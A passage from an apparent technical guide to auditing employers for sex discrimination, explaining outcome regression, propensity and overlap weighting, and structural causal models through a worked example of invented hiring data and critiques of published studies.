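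In 1988 Neumark proposed a reference that sets w to the share of men at each level of the covariates. The reference rates are then the hiring rates for both sexes combined, 0.56 and 0.24, and the unexplained part is 11.7 points. Flachaire and Picard warn that this figure falls towards zero if the analyst includes a covariate that predicts sex but does not affect the outcome, such as hair length. Neumark based the proposal on a model of how a labour market would set wages without discrimination. That may suit a study of a whole market, but an auditor asking how one employer would have treated its female applicants had they been men should use the men's rates.

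### Extrapolation

A regression predicts an outcome for any covariate values, including values that no one in one of the groups has. Suppose the employer recorded years of experience, no woman had more than 10, and the women's hiring rate rose steadily from 0.20 at 2 years to 0.40 at 10. A straight line fitted to the women's data predicts that a man with 20 years' experience would have a 0.65 chance of being hired if he were treated as a woman. A decision tree predicts about 0.40, because it averages the outcomes of similar people in the data. Both models may fit the women's data well, and there is no way to tell from the data which prediction is right for the man.

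To check for extrapolation, the auditor should count how many members of the reference group have covariates similar to those of each person whose outcome the model fills in. The auditor should then refit with a model of a different form and compare the estimates. If they change a lot, and the change comes from people with no counterparts in the reference group, the result depends on the model's form. The saturated model of the invented data doesn't extrapolate, because no cell is empty.

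Large datasets do not remove the problem, because analysts tend to use more covariates when they have more data. Flachaire and Picard cite a study by Strittmatter and Wunsch of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland. When matched on the ten variables most important for men's wages, 55 percent of women in the private sector had no comparable man.

The usual remedy is trimming, or removing people who have no counterparts in the other group. The estimate then describes only those who remain. Flachaire and Picard point out that applying it to the full population in effect assumes no unexplained gap among the people removed. That assumption would favor an employer whose most segregated jobs also had the worst discrimination, so an audit should report how many people it trimmed and who they were.

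### Shrinkage of the group effect

Auditors with many covariates often use machine-learning methods such as lasso, ridge regression or boosted trees. These methods shrink or drop some of the relationships in the data to predict new cases better. But the protected attribute may add little to predictive accuracy even when its effect is large. In the invented data, predictions from experience and sex have a mean squared error of 0.210, compared with 0.214 for predictions from experience alone. A method that dropped sex to simplify the model would predict 0.56 and 0.24 for both sexes. Both population means would then be 0.40, so the estimated effect would be zero instead of 15 points.

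Partial shrinkage also lowers the estimated effect. Suppose the method pulls each of the four hiring rates towards the rate for both sexes at that level of experience, as if 100 extra applicants hired at the combined rate had joined each cell. The rate for highly experienced men falls only from 0.60 to 0.592 because there are 400 of them. The rate for the 100 highly experienced women rises from 0.40 to 0.48. The estimated effect falls to 9.1 points.

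Comparing each group's average prediction with its average outcome reveals this error. The predictions now average 0.278 for women, whose actual hiring rate was 0.25, and 0.488 for men, whose actual rate was 0.50.

Separate models for men and women have no group coefficient to shrink, but their covariate coefficients can still shrink, which can push the estimate the other way. If the men's model gave no weight to experience, it would predict 0.50 for everybody, and the women's difference would be the full raw gap of 25 points instead of 12.5. The group averages would not reveal the mistake, because the men's predictions and outcomes both average 0.50. The auditor therefore also has to compare predictions with outcomes at each level of the important covariates. For highly experienced men, the model predicts 0.50, but the average outcome in the file is 0.60. This comparison is best made on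 people left out of the fitting, because a flexible model can match its fitting data too closely.

An auditor can also use the real covariates to simulate outcomes with a known group effect, then measure how much of that effect the method recovers. A bootstrap can't replace these checks, because the method shrinks the effect in every resample and the interval is centered on the wrong value. Doubly robust estimators, which add a propensity model, can correct some of this error.

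### Career histories and the gender wage gap

Studies of the gender wage gap usually summarise a person's career in a few numbers, such as years of experience, and a broad category for the current job. Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, put the whole sequence of jobs into the outcome model. They used about 91,000 observations from 1990 to 2019 in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. This is far too little data to estimate a wage for every possible sequence of 330 occupations, so they began with CAREER, a foundation model, which is a model trained on a very large dataset that researchers can then adapt to a smaller one. CAREER had learned from about 24 million CVs to predict a person's next job.

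They estimate the within-group difference for women, which is the average gap between women's expected log wages and those of men with the same history and other characteristics. Converted from logs, the results are ratios of women's wages to men's.

| Adjustment | Wage ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.775 |
| Linear regression on career summaries | 0.886 |
| Full history, projection fine-tuning | 0.904 |
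| Full history, multi-task fine-tuning | 0.907 |
| Full history, difference-based fine-tuning | 0.934 |

The unexplained shortfall is thus 11.4 percent with the summaries and between 6.6 and 9.6 percent with full histories.

The three versions of fine-tuning, or adapting the model to the survey, address a problem similar to shrinkage. CAREER compresses each history into a short list of numbers, which can lose information that helps explain the gap. Vafa and colleagues show that the resulting bias is the average product of two errors, one in the expected wage and one in the odds of being a woman. Losing information related to only one of these causes no bias, but a model trained only to predict wages can still lose information related to both. Multi-task fine-tuning trains the model to predict wages and sex together, projection fine-tuning alternates between the two, and difference-based fine-tuning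 models the wage difference directly.

The researchers tested these methods on 270 datasets with real career histories but simulated wages and sexes, so they knew the true gap. All three did better overall than training on wages alone, especially when wages and sex depended on the same career features. On the real data, training on wages alone gave the best wage predictions, explaining 51.5 percent of the variance compared with 46.8 percent for the multi-task version. An auditor who chose a model by its predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen the method that did worse in the simulations.

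Extrapolation seems to have had little effect on the results. The main analysis excluded workers whose estimated probability of being a woman was below 1 percent or above 99 percent, which cut the sample from 91,568 observations to 77,098. Raising the threshold to 5 percent left 53,618, and the difference-based ratio was still 0.934.

The reported precision is less convincing. The standard errors of about 0.001 leave out the uncertainty from fitting the models, because Vafa and colleagues kept the fitted models fixed when they bootstrapped. The three estimates based on full histories range from 0.904 to 0.934. They prefer 0.934 because the method behind it did best on a validation score designed for differences between groups. In the simulations, the score's average correlation with the true error ranged from 0.27 to 0.58 when wages and sex depended on the same features, and was close to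 zero when they shared none. The range of the three estimates is therefore a safer summary than any one of them.

The usual summaries omit the path people took into management. Managers who used to be computer scientists or engineering technicians are more than 80 percent men and earn more than other managers. They may have different skills, or do a different job that the survey also codes as "manager".

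Oaxaca described the decomposition as separating discrimination from differences in productivity. But Vafa, Blei and Athey, in *Decomposing Changes in the Gender Wage Gap over Worker Careers*, call such decompositions descriptive and say they are not trying to measure discrimination. The more cautious reading is right for these data, because the unexplained part includes the effects of anything the survey did not record, and the explained part can include discrimination that kept women out of engineering.

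## Propensity weighting, step by step

Outcome regression needs a model of how the employer decides. Propensity weighting needs a model of who belongs to which group and leaves the hiring decisions unmodelled. The propensity score, e(X), is the probability of belonging to a group given the covariates, here the probability of being a woman. If women are a fifth of the applicants at some level of the covariates, counting each of them five times lets them stand in for everyone at that level. In symbols,

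E[Y(woman)] = E[ 1(A = woman) Y / e(X) ]

E[Y(man)] = E[ 1(A = man) Y / (1 − e(X)) ],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The equations require the same causal assumptions as outcome regression. The procedure again has five steps:

1. Choose the covariates, and fit a model that predicts group membership from them. Most analysts use logistic regression.
2. Give each woman the weight 1/e(X) and each man the weight 1/(1 − e(X)).
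3. Check that the weighted groups have similar covariates and that nobody has an extreme weight. If either check fails, change the model or the population and start again.
4. Average the outcomes in each group, using the weights.
5. Bootstrap the whole procedure, refitting the model in every resample.

The auditor uses the outcomes only at step 4, so they can revise the model many times without seeing how each version changes the result. This is a useful protection when the employer is paying for the audit. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, recommend a rich model and suggest checking it by sorting people into tenths by score and comparing each group's predicted and actual shares within each tenth. But a richer model pushes scores towards 0 and 1, which makes the estimate less precise.

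### What the score describes

Propensity scores are most familiar from treatment studies, where the score is a patient's chance of receiving the treatment. Nobody assigns applicants a sex or race, so some health researchers have hesitated to use the scores to compare these groups. Li and Li (2022), in *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis*, argue that this hesitation is misplaced. The score summarises the covariates, and weighting by it balances the groups however people came to be in them. A score of 0.2 for highly experienced applicants means only that 100 of those 500 people are women.

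The weighted gap can therefore serve as a description, which Li and Li call an average controlled difference. This use requires overlap but not unconfoundedness or the absence of interference. An auditor who suspects that the file is missing something the employer considered can still report the gap that remains after adjusting for experience, but not as an effect of perceived sex.

The score also depends on how the people in the file were sampled. Suppose the auditor received all the men's applications but only a random half of the women's. Women would then be 50 of the 450 highly experienced applicants, and their score would be 0.11 instead of 0.2. The auditor can correct this by counting each sampled woman twice, both when estimating the scores and when averaging the outcomes. *What's the Weight?* (2024) addresses the same problem in complex health surveys, where the chance of selection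 can depend on race, by combining survey weights with propensity weights.

### The invented applicants

Women are 100 of the 500 applicants with high experience and 300 of the 500 with low experience, which gives these scores and weights:

| Experience | Score | Weight per woman | Weight per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Low | 0.6 | 1.67 | 2.5 |

The employer hired 40 highly experienced women and 60 with low experience, so the weighted number of hires is 40 × 5 + 60 × 1.67 = 300. Divided by 1,000, this gives E[Y(woman)] = 0.30. For men the sum is 240 × 1.25 + 60 × 2.5 = 450, so E[Y(man)] = 0.45. The effect is 15 percentage points, as with outcome regression.

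To check balance, analysts usually divide the difference between the groups' averages for a covariate by its standard deviation. As a rule of thumb, they often accept a standardised difference below 0.1. Before weighting, two thirds of the men and a quarter of the women have high experience, which is a standardised difference of 0.92. After weighting, the share is one half in both groups, so the difference is zero.

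Unequal weights make an average less precise. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size for the women is 1,000² / 3,333 = 300, so the weighted average of 400 women is about as precise as a simple average of 300. For the 600 men, the effective sample size is 533. Weighting therefore raises the variance of the gap by about 25 percent, assuming that outcomes vary equally in every cell.

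A bootstrap that recalculates the scores gives a standard error of about 3.4 points, the same as for outcome regression. Treating the scores as known would give about 3.5. Estimating the scores improves precision because it corrects for chance imbalances in the sample.

To estimate what would have happened to the actual women if the employer had seen them as men, the auditor leaves the women unweighted and gives each man the odds e(X)/(1 − e(X)). Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, derive these weights from Bayes' rule:

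P(x | woman) / P(x | man) = [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] × [P(man) / P(woman)].

The last factor is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we average. The odds are 0.25 at high experience and 1.5 at low. Weighted by these odds, the 400 highly experienced men count as 100 people and the 200 others as 300, which is the women's mix of experience. The men's weighted hires are 240 × 0.25 + 60 × 1.5 = 150 out of 400, or 0.375, which again matches outcome regression.

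Odds weights can also help locate discrimination within a group. For each person, Qureshi and colleagues find the most similar people in the file and compare the refusal rate of those in the protected group with the weighted rate of the others. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, use the weights to model what a prediction tool would have produced for members of the protected group under equal treatment, then search for the subgroup whose actual predictions differ most from that estimate. They found biases that earlier audits had missed in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.

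### Normalization

At step 4 the auditor can divide the sum of the weighted outcomes by the number of people in the file, which gives the unnormalized or Horvitz–Thompson estimator, or by the sum of the group's weights, which gives the normalized or Hájek estimator. In the invented data each group's weights add up to 1,000, the number of people in the file, so the two estimators give the same result. Weights from a fitted logistic model rarely add up to exactly the number of people. If the women's weights added up to 1,100 and the employer had hired every woman, the unnormalized estimate of their hiring rate would be 110 percent.

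Makhlouf and colleagues compare the two formulas on their table of 24 applicants. They report an effect of 0.25 without normalization and 0.125, the true value, with it. The 0.25 looks like an arithmetic error. The weighted hires are 12 for women and 9 for men, and each group's weights add up to 24, so both formulas give 12/24 − 9/24 = 0.125. Dividing by 12, the number of people in each group, gives 0.25. Unconfoundedness fails in that table, and the estimate of 0.125 is correct only because the errors in the two types of job cancel.

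The two versions always give the same estimate when the scores are the observed shares in each cell, a result that the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets as an exercise. The book also includes a real dataset where they differ widely. Normalized weighting estimates an effect of −0.156 and unnormalized weighting −1.516, while outcome regression estimates −0.017. Limiting the scores to between 0.1 and 0.9 changes the weighted estimates to −0.054 and −0.713, respectively.

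Normalizing usually lowers the variance, but not always (*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, 2026). *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) places the normalized and unnormalized versions in a larger family of estimators and shows that neither has the smallest mean squared error. For an audit, the normalized version is a sensible default because it keeps an estimated hiring rate between 0 and 1.

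### Why audits strain overlap

A woman with a score of 0.01 has a weight of 100. In a sample of 1,000, hiring her adds 100/1,000 = 0.10 to the unnormalized mean. If we added one such hire to the invented file, the women's estimate would rise from 0.30 to 0.40 without normalization or 0.36 with it, and the women's effective sample size would fall from 300 to 91.

Li and colleagues compared the health spending of 9,830 White and 1,446 Asian adults in a US survey, adjusting for 31 covariates. One Asian woman had a body mass index of 55.4, the highest in her group, and her estimated probability of being White was close to 1. She therefore received 32.9 percent of the Asian group's total weight. Weighting made the two groups less alike, which a balance check would show.

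Discrimination audits are especially prone to the problem because ordinary records often predict sex or race well. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) trained models to predict sex from 709,000 applications to US technology firms. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a model correctly ranks a randomly chosen man and woman. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a simple word-frequency model reached 0.88. After they matched men and women on experience, education and skills, and removed names, gendered words and hobbies, the simple model still scored 0.75 and a language model scored 0.82.

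Some of these predictors are unrelated to a person's qualifications. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had older language models write German CVs from 30 real job-matching profiles, each paired with 40 names. After the researchers removed names and gendered word forms, a classifier still identified the sex of the name with an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Much of the signal came from *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. The classifier could barely tell whether the removed name was German or Turkish.

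An auditor should leave such a word out of the propensity model unless recruiters respond to it. Qureshi and colleagues similarly drop variables that are close proxies for the group, such as those with a correlation above 0.95. But if the employer uses such a variable, dropping it hides the lack of overlap and violates unconfoundedness.

In pay audits, many of the awkward covariates are ones that employers do use. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, found that 89 percent of women in the Swiss private sector and 70 percent in the public sector lacked a comparable man on at least one recorded determinant of wages. Their weighting estimates showed no clear pattern, and they think scores close to 1 may be the reason. Adding covariates makes the overlap problem worse. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional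 covariates*, prove that if scores must stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, the average difference between the groups' covariates has to shrink as the number of covariates grows.

### Trimming and overlap weights

The simplest remedy is to trim everyone whose score falls outside a chosen range, often 0.1 to 0.9. All the invented applicants fall within that range. A range of 0.25 to 0.75 would remove the 500 with high experience, and the estimated effect would be the 10-point gap among the rest.

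Some analysts keep everyone but move extreme scores to the nearest limit. With a lower limit of 0.25, the highly experienced would make up 44 percent of the weighted women and 52 percent of the weighted men, so the groups would no longer match. The estimated effect would be 16.6 points, which is not the correct effect for any of the populations considered so far.

The choice of limits can change the estimate a lot. Using the same health survey, Li and colleagues estimated how much more White adults spent than Hispanic adults. The difference was $699 with everyone included, $1,326 after they dropped people with scores outside 0.05 to 0.95, and $1,171 with limits of 0.1 and 0.9.

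They propose overlap weights instead, which give each woman 1 − e(X) and each man e(X). These weights never exceed 1 and are largest for people who resemble the other group. In the invented data, women get 0.8 at high experience and 0.4 at low, and men get 0.2 and 0.6. Each group then counts as 80 people with high experience and 120 with low, so 40 percent of the weighted population has high experience. The weighted hiring rates are 0.42 for men and 0.28 for women, a gap of 14 percentage points.

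A linear regression with one coefficient for sex and one for experience also gives 14 points, because least squares weights the two levels of experience in the same way. Auditors who report the sex coefficient from this regression are therefore describing the overlap population, perhaps without realising it.

Among all weights that balance the groups, overlap weights give the smallest variance in large samples when outcomes are equally variable. The advantage is small in the invented data, where they raise the variance by 20 percent instead of 25. In the comparison of White and Asian health spending it is large:

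| Weights | White minus Asian spending | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,764 | $233 |
| Inverse probability | $2,253 | $735 |
| Odds, matching Asian to White adults | $2,399 | $817 |
| Overlap | $1,274 | $226 |

The estimates differ partly because they describe different populations and partly because the inverse and odds weights failed to balance the covariates. We can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from each.

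Overlap weights from a logistic regression also make the weighted average of every covariate in the model exactly equal in the two groups. This makes the usual balance check useless for those covariates, because the differences would be zero even if the model had the wrong form. The auditor should instead check squares and combinations of them, such as the share of applicants who have both high experience and a licence.

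Li and colleagues argue that the overlap population is often interesting in its own right. In medicine, it can consist of patients for whom doctors disagree about the best treatment. The argument is less persuasive for an audit. A regulator usually wants to know about the women who applied, but overlap weights give little influence to a woman whose career is typical only of women, and she may well be the one who complained. Overlap weights are better suited to testing whether an employer treats similar men and women differently. An auditor who uses them should report the weighted population's characteristics, so that readers know which applicants the estimate mainly describes.

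Weighting can also change variables the auditor meant to leave alone. Li and Li adjusted the survey for health but wanted to keep racial differences in income and education, following the Institute of Medicine's definition of a disparity. Healthier people tend to be richer, so weighting on health also shifts income. To undo this, they combined the socioeconomic variables into an index, used people's ranks to restore each group's original distribution of it, and predicted spending again. With overlap weights, the White–Asian difference in spending fell from $1,227 to $1,063. With inverse weights, it went from $2,167 to −$933, with a standard error of $1,963.

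Audits of race often compare more than two groups. If an auditor compares each minority with White applicants separately, trimming or overlap weighting creates a different population for each comparison, so a larger gap for one minority may reflect only the difference between those populations. *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments* (2018) extends overlap weights so that White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people can all be compared in the same population.

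McClean, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing causal parameters with many treatments and positivity violations*, propose a test for any such measure, which they developed for comparing healthcare providers. If one treatment gives better average outcomes than another at every level of the covariates, its estimate should also be higher. Several standard measures fail this test, but trimmed means pass if the trimming uses all the treatments' propensity scores at once.

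### FACE and FACT

Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turn the population and within-group effects into two definitions of fairness. A decision process is "fair on average causal effect" (FACE) if

E[Y(a) − Y(a′)] = 0

over the whole population. It is "fair on average causal effect on the treated" (FACT) if

E[Y(a) − Y(a′) | A = a] = 0

among the people in group a. The invented employer fails both, by 15 points for all applicants and 12.5 for the women.

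To estimate FACE, Khademi and colleagues ran a weighted regression of the outcome on the group and the covariates. They used stabilised weights, which are the inverse weights multiplied by the share of people in each person's group. For the invented women, this turns 5 and 1.67 into 2 and 0.67. Multiplying all of a group's weights by the same constant doesn't change the group's normalised average. To estimate FACT, they matched members of the protected group to similar people outside it, using four methods, and ran the same kind of regression on the matched data.

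They applied both measures to two real datasets. The first was the Adult census data, which had 46,033 people after cleaning, and the outcome was earning more than $50,000 a year. The second covered 7,593 police stops of Black-Hispanic and White men in New York in 2014, and the outcome was arrest.

| Data | FACE odds ratio | FACT odds ratios, four matching methods |
|---|---|---|
| Adult: women against men | 0.34 (p = 0.003) | 0.52 to 0.56 (all p < 0.001) |
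| Stops: Black-Hispanic against White | 1.31 (p = 0.03) | 1.05 to 1.38 (p from 0.08 to 0.79) |

Khademi and colleagues conclude that FACE shows possible racial bias in arrests and FACT does not, and suggest that the different populations may explain this. That explanation isn't necessary, because the FACT estimates lie on both sides of 1.31 and have larger standard errors. The results differ in statistical significance, but the data give no good evidence that the effects themselves differ.

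The Adult result is stronger because every method finds a substantial disadvantage for women, but the size of that disadvantage is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval for the FACE odds ratio of about 0.17 to 0.70, which is very wide for 46,033 people. Poor overlap is a likely reason. Before matching, the average scores of women and men, measured in log-odds, were 3.35 standard deviations apart, and exact matching found no pairs.

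The odds ratios also compare people with the same covariates, so they don't convert directly into the differences between averages in the definitions. An auditor who wants percentage points can average the weighted outcomes instead. Khademi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates probably capture direct effects of sex and race rather than total effects, since covariates such as working hours are unlikely to be causes of either.

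They also tested the methods on 1,000 simulated people whose outcome did not depend on the protected attribute, and found effects of practically zero. This is weak evidence that the weights work, because the simulated outcome was an exact linear function of the covariates, with no noise. The regression would have given zero with any weights.

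## Structural causal models, step by step

Outcome regression and propensity weighting, as used so far, hold experience fixed. To estimate the effect of sex from birth, the auditor also has to model how sex changes experience. A structural causal model (SCM) has one equation for experience and another for hiring, so a change in sex can affect hiring both directly and through experience.

In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Plečko and Bareinboim set out the standard definition, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An SCM consists of observed variables, unobserved background variables, a function that produces each observed variable from its direct causes and some of the background variables, and a probability distribution for the background variables. These background variables are the noise, and they stand for every influence the model leaves out. The auditor works through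 six steps:

1. Draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it might directly affect.
2. Write an equation for each variable, using its direct causes and a noise term.
3. Fit the equations to the records.
4. Replace the equation for A with a fixed value, such as "woman", and leave the other equations alone.
5. Solve the remaining equations in causal order, so that the change reaches everything downstream of A.
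6. Average Y over the noise. Then repeat steps 4 to 6 with the other value of A.

Step 4 is an intervention, often written do(A = a), which replaces the equation for A with A = a. The potential outcome Y(a) is the value of Y that solves the new set of equations. Leaving the other equations unchanged assumes modularity, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute.

An arrow in the graph allows one variable to have a direct effect on another, but that effect may be zero. Omitting the arrow is a stronger assumption because it requires the effect to be zero. A two-headed dashed arrow means that two variables may share an unobserved cause.

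Plečko and Bareinboim use the Berkeley admissions as an example. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let D be 1 for people who apply to a science department. In their model, the chance of applying to science is 0.5 + λA and the chance of admission is 0.1 + αA + βD. Setting A to 1 and then to 0 changes the admission rate by

α + λβ,

where α is the effect of sex on the admission decision itself and λβ is the effect through the choice of department. Men have a 14-point advantage in their version of the data, which fits α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7. A university with α = 0.14 and λ = 0 would have the same gap. Only the records of who applied where can tell the two apart.

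### The invented applicants

Suppose that sex affects experience, that both affect hiring, and that no two of the three variables share an unrecorded cause. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, let M be 1 for high experience, and let each noise term be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. These two equations reproduce every rate in the table of applicants:

M = 1 if U_M < 2/3 − (5/12)A

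Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.30 + 0.30M − 0.10A − 0.10AM.

If everyone's sex is set to "man", two thirds of them have high experience, and the employer hires a share of 2/3 × 0.60 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.50. If it is set to "woman", a quarter have high experience, and the employer hires a share of 1/4 × 0.40 + 3/4 × 0.20 = 0.25. The total effect of being a woman on the hiring rate is therefore −0.25, with a standard error of about 0.03.

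This equals the raw gap because the model has no confounder, meaning no variable that affects hiring and is associated with sex without being caused by it. It is larger than the 15 points from the earlier methods because experience now changes along with sex. The calculation ignores any influence of sex on who applied.

### Splitting the effect by pathway

The total effect combines the employer's treatment of women with women's lower experience. To separate them, the auditor calculates the hiring rate for each combination of one sex's experience and the other's treatment:

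| | Treated as men | Treated as women |
|---|---|---|
| Men's experience | 0.50 | 0.333 |
| Women's experience | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The total effect is the bottom-right cell of the table minus the top-left cell, and we can split it into direct and indirect effects in two ways. If we change the treatment first and then experience, the direct effect is −0.167 and the indirect effect is −0.083. If we change experience first, the indirect effect and the direct effect are both −0.125.

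In symbols, the first direct effect is

E[Y(woman, M(man))] − E[Y(man, M(man))],

where Y(woman, M(man)) is the decision on someone whom the employer treats as a woman but who has the experience they would have had as a man. Statisticians call this a natural direct effect, because the mediator takes whatever value it would naturally have had for each person.

The order matters because sex and experience interact. The employer penalises women more at high experience, so the direct effect is larger with the men's mix of experience. High experience adds 30 points for a man but only 20 for a woman, so the same shortfall in experience makes a difference of 12.5 points at the men's rates and 8.3 at the women's. If the employer penalised women equally at both levels, the order would not matter.

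A common mistake is to add the two effects that both start from the men's position. In the invented data they come to −0.167 − 0.125 = −0.292, which overshoots the total by 0.10 × 5/12 = 0.042. Plečko and Bareinboim give the correct formula, in which the indirect effect runs backwards, from woman to man, and the auditor subtracts it:

total effect (man to woman) = direct effect (man to woman) − indirect effect (woman to man).

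These are the same figures as in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Calling them direct and indirect effects requires the graph to be right as well.

Choosing the order is the same as choosing the reference group in that decomposition, so −0.125 is the direct effect for a complaint brought by women. Mahajan (2025), in *CausalFairnessInAction*, instead averages the two orders, which would give −0.146 and −0.104 here. The averages sum to the total, but neither is the effect for an identifiable group of people.

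With several mediators, the auditor can divide the indirect effect further, for example between experience and education. That division also depends on the order in which the mediators change. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, prove that the order does not matter if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of one another given the protected attribute and the confounders. Experience and education are unlikely to be independent in this way.

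Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct effect to disparate treatment, the legal doctrine against using a protected attribute in a decision. They connect disparate impact to the effects through other routes. A business can defend a disparate impact by showing that the criterion behind it is necessary for the job. An SCM can measure how much of a gap passes through experience, but it can't show whether the job requires that experience.

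### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow among 20 variables is hard, and an auditor may have no good reason for many of them. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore propose the standard fairness model, which sorts the variables into four groups:

- the protected attribute, A
- confounders, Z, which A does not affect but which may be associated with it
- mediators, M, which A may affect
- the outcome, Y.

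In the causal model for COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, race is the attribute, age and sex are confounders, and juvenile offences, previous offences and the degree of the charge are mediators. Race doesn't cause age, but the two are correlated in the data, perhaps because of an unrecorded shared history. The model allows for this correlation without specifying its cause.

The auditor doesn't need to know how the variables within a group affect each other. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that any two graphs with the same four groups give the same total, direct and indirect effects. For COMPAS, it makes no difference whether juvenile offences lead to later ones or both reflect something else. Berarducci and colleagues write the effects of a change from a₀ to a₁ as

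TE = Σ [P(y | a₁, z) − P(y | a₀, z)] P(z)

DE = Σ [P(y | a₁, z, m) − P(y | a₀, z, m)] P(m | a₀, z) P(z)

IE = Σ P(y | a₀, z, m) [P(m | a₁, z) − P(m | a₀, z)] P(z),

where the sums run over all values of z and m. Every term is a rate that the auditor can estimate from the records, so nobody has to specify the noise. The raw gap minus the total effect is the spurious effect, the part that comes from confounders.

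An average direct effect can still hide discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a start-up that favours men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. The two gaps cancel out, so the natural direct effect is zero. The auditor can find the problem by calculating the direct effect separately at each level of the confounders, which the standard fairness model also allows.

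The main assumption is that no hidden cause links the groups, apart from whatever links the attribute to the confounders. The invented data show how much this matters. Suppose a quarter of people would gain high experience whatever their sex, five in twelve would gain it only as men, and a third would never gain it. Suppose also that the employer ignores experience and responds to a hidden trait that sorts people into these three types. If they were men, it would hire 60 percent of the first two types and 30 percent of the third. If they were women, it would hire 40 percent of the first type and 20 percent of the other two. These rules produce the same table of applicants, and the total effect is still −0.25, but all of it is now direct.

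Plečko and Bareinboim make the same point with two models that they say produce identical data. The point is correct, but their example seems to contain a slip. The models have raw gaps of 38 and 24 points, so any auditor could tell them apart.

### One person's counterfactual

The standard fairness model gives average effects for everyone, for one group, or for people with the same confounder values. It doesn't give the effect for people with a particular outcome, such as the women the employer rejected, or for any one of them. To estimate those effects, the auditor must first infer each person's likely noise terms from the records.

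Take a woman with low experience whom the employer rejected. Would she have got the job if she had been male from birth? Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2023), in *Simulating counterfactuals*, describe the three standard steps: update the noise using the evidence, intervene, and predict. With the equations above, they work like this:

1. Her low experience means that U_M is at least 1/4, and her rejection means that U_Y is at least 0.20.
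2. Set her sex to "man".
3. She now has high experience if U_M is below 2/3, which has a probability of 5/9. Her chance of the job is 0.50 with high experience and 0.125 with low, or 1/3 overall.

The calculation of the population averages skipped the first step because it used new random draws of the noise. That step requires much stronger assumptions. As Karvanen and colleagues note, the auditor must know the full equations and the noise distribution.

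The equations above assume that low values of the noise help both sexes, so people who do well as women would also do well as men. If low values instead help men and high values help women, the auditor can adjust the equations so that the graph and every rate in the table stay the same. The population averages are still 0.50 and 0.25, but the rejected woman's chance of getting the job as a man rises from 1/3 to 17/24, or about 0.71. The first version is more plausible, but no record of hiring decisions could show that it is correct.

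The problem affects counterfactual fairness, a criterion Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Under this criterion, a prediction about a person must be the same as it would have been if their protected attribute had been different. Plečko and Bareinboim test it on an invented firm where women perform one unit better than men on average, but a biased manager pays men one unit more for the same performance. The two effects cancel for every employee, so the firm satisfies the criterion despite the manager's bias. If the noise in performance instead works in opposite directions for men and women, the firm fails the criterion, even though the graph and the data are the same.

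Karvanen and colleagues suggest a way to use individual counterfactuals without knowing the true model. The auditor chooses several reasonable causal models, simulates people from each, and runs the prediction tool on them. A tool that treats people unfairly under even one of these models is not fair in general. The method works well for finding problems in software that the auditor can rerun. It is less useful for showing that a tool is fair, because a critic can always propose another reasonable model.

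### Testing the graph

Missing arrows in a graph imply that some variables are independent, perhaps after adjusting for others, and an auditor can check these independencies in the data. Suppose the invented employer claims that sex affects hiring only through experience. Its graph then has no arrow from sex to hiring, and if this graph is correct, the employer should hire equally experienced men and women at the same rate. It hired 60 percent of the highly experienced men and 40 percent of the highly experienced women, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors, so the auditor can reject the graph.

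The auditor's own graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independencies, and no data on these three variables could contradict it. More generally, if few possible results would have ruled out a graph, passing a test is weak evidence for it.

Tests often can't determine the direction of an arrow either. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, explains that graphs in the same Markov equivalence class imply the same independencies. For example, if education affects experience and experience affects pay, then education and pay are independent among people with equal experience. The same is true if both arrows point the other way, or if experience affects both education and pay. Tests can determine the direction of the arrows at a collider, where two variables with no arrow between them both affect a third. The two are independent overall but usually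 related among people with the same value of the third. Where tests fail, the order of events may help, because a job offer can't affect the experience someone had before applying.

Methods that build a graph from independencies also assume faithfulness, meaning that effects do not cancel exactly. The firm with the biased manager violates this assumption because sex affects pay by two routes that cancel, leaving sex and pay unrelated in its records. Performance is related to both, so an algorithm that relied on the independencies would produce a graph in which sex and pay are separate causes of performance. The graph would omit the manager's bias and reverse the direction of causation between performance and pay.

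Hidden common causes are another difficulty. The employer who responds to a hidden trait produces the same table as the one who responds to experience, so no test on that table can distinguish them.

### When several graphs are plausible

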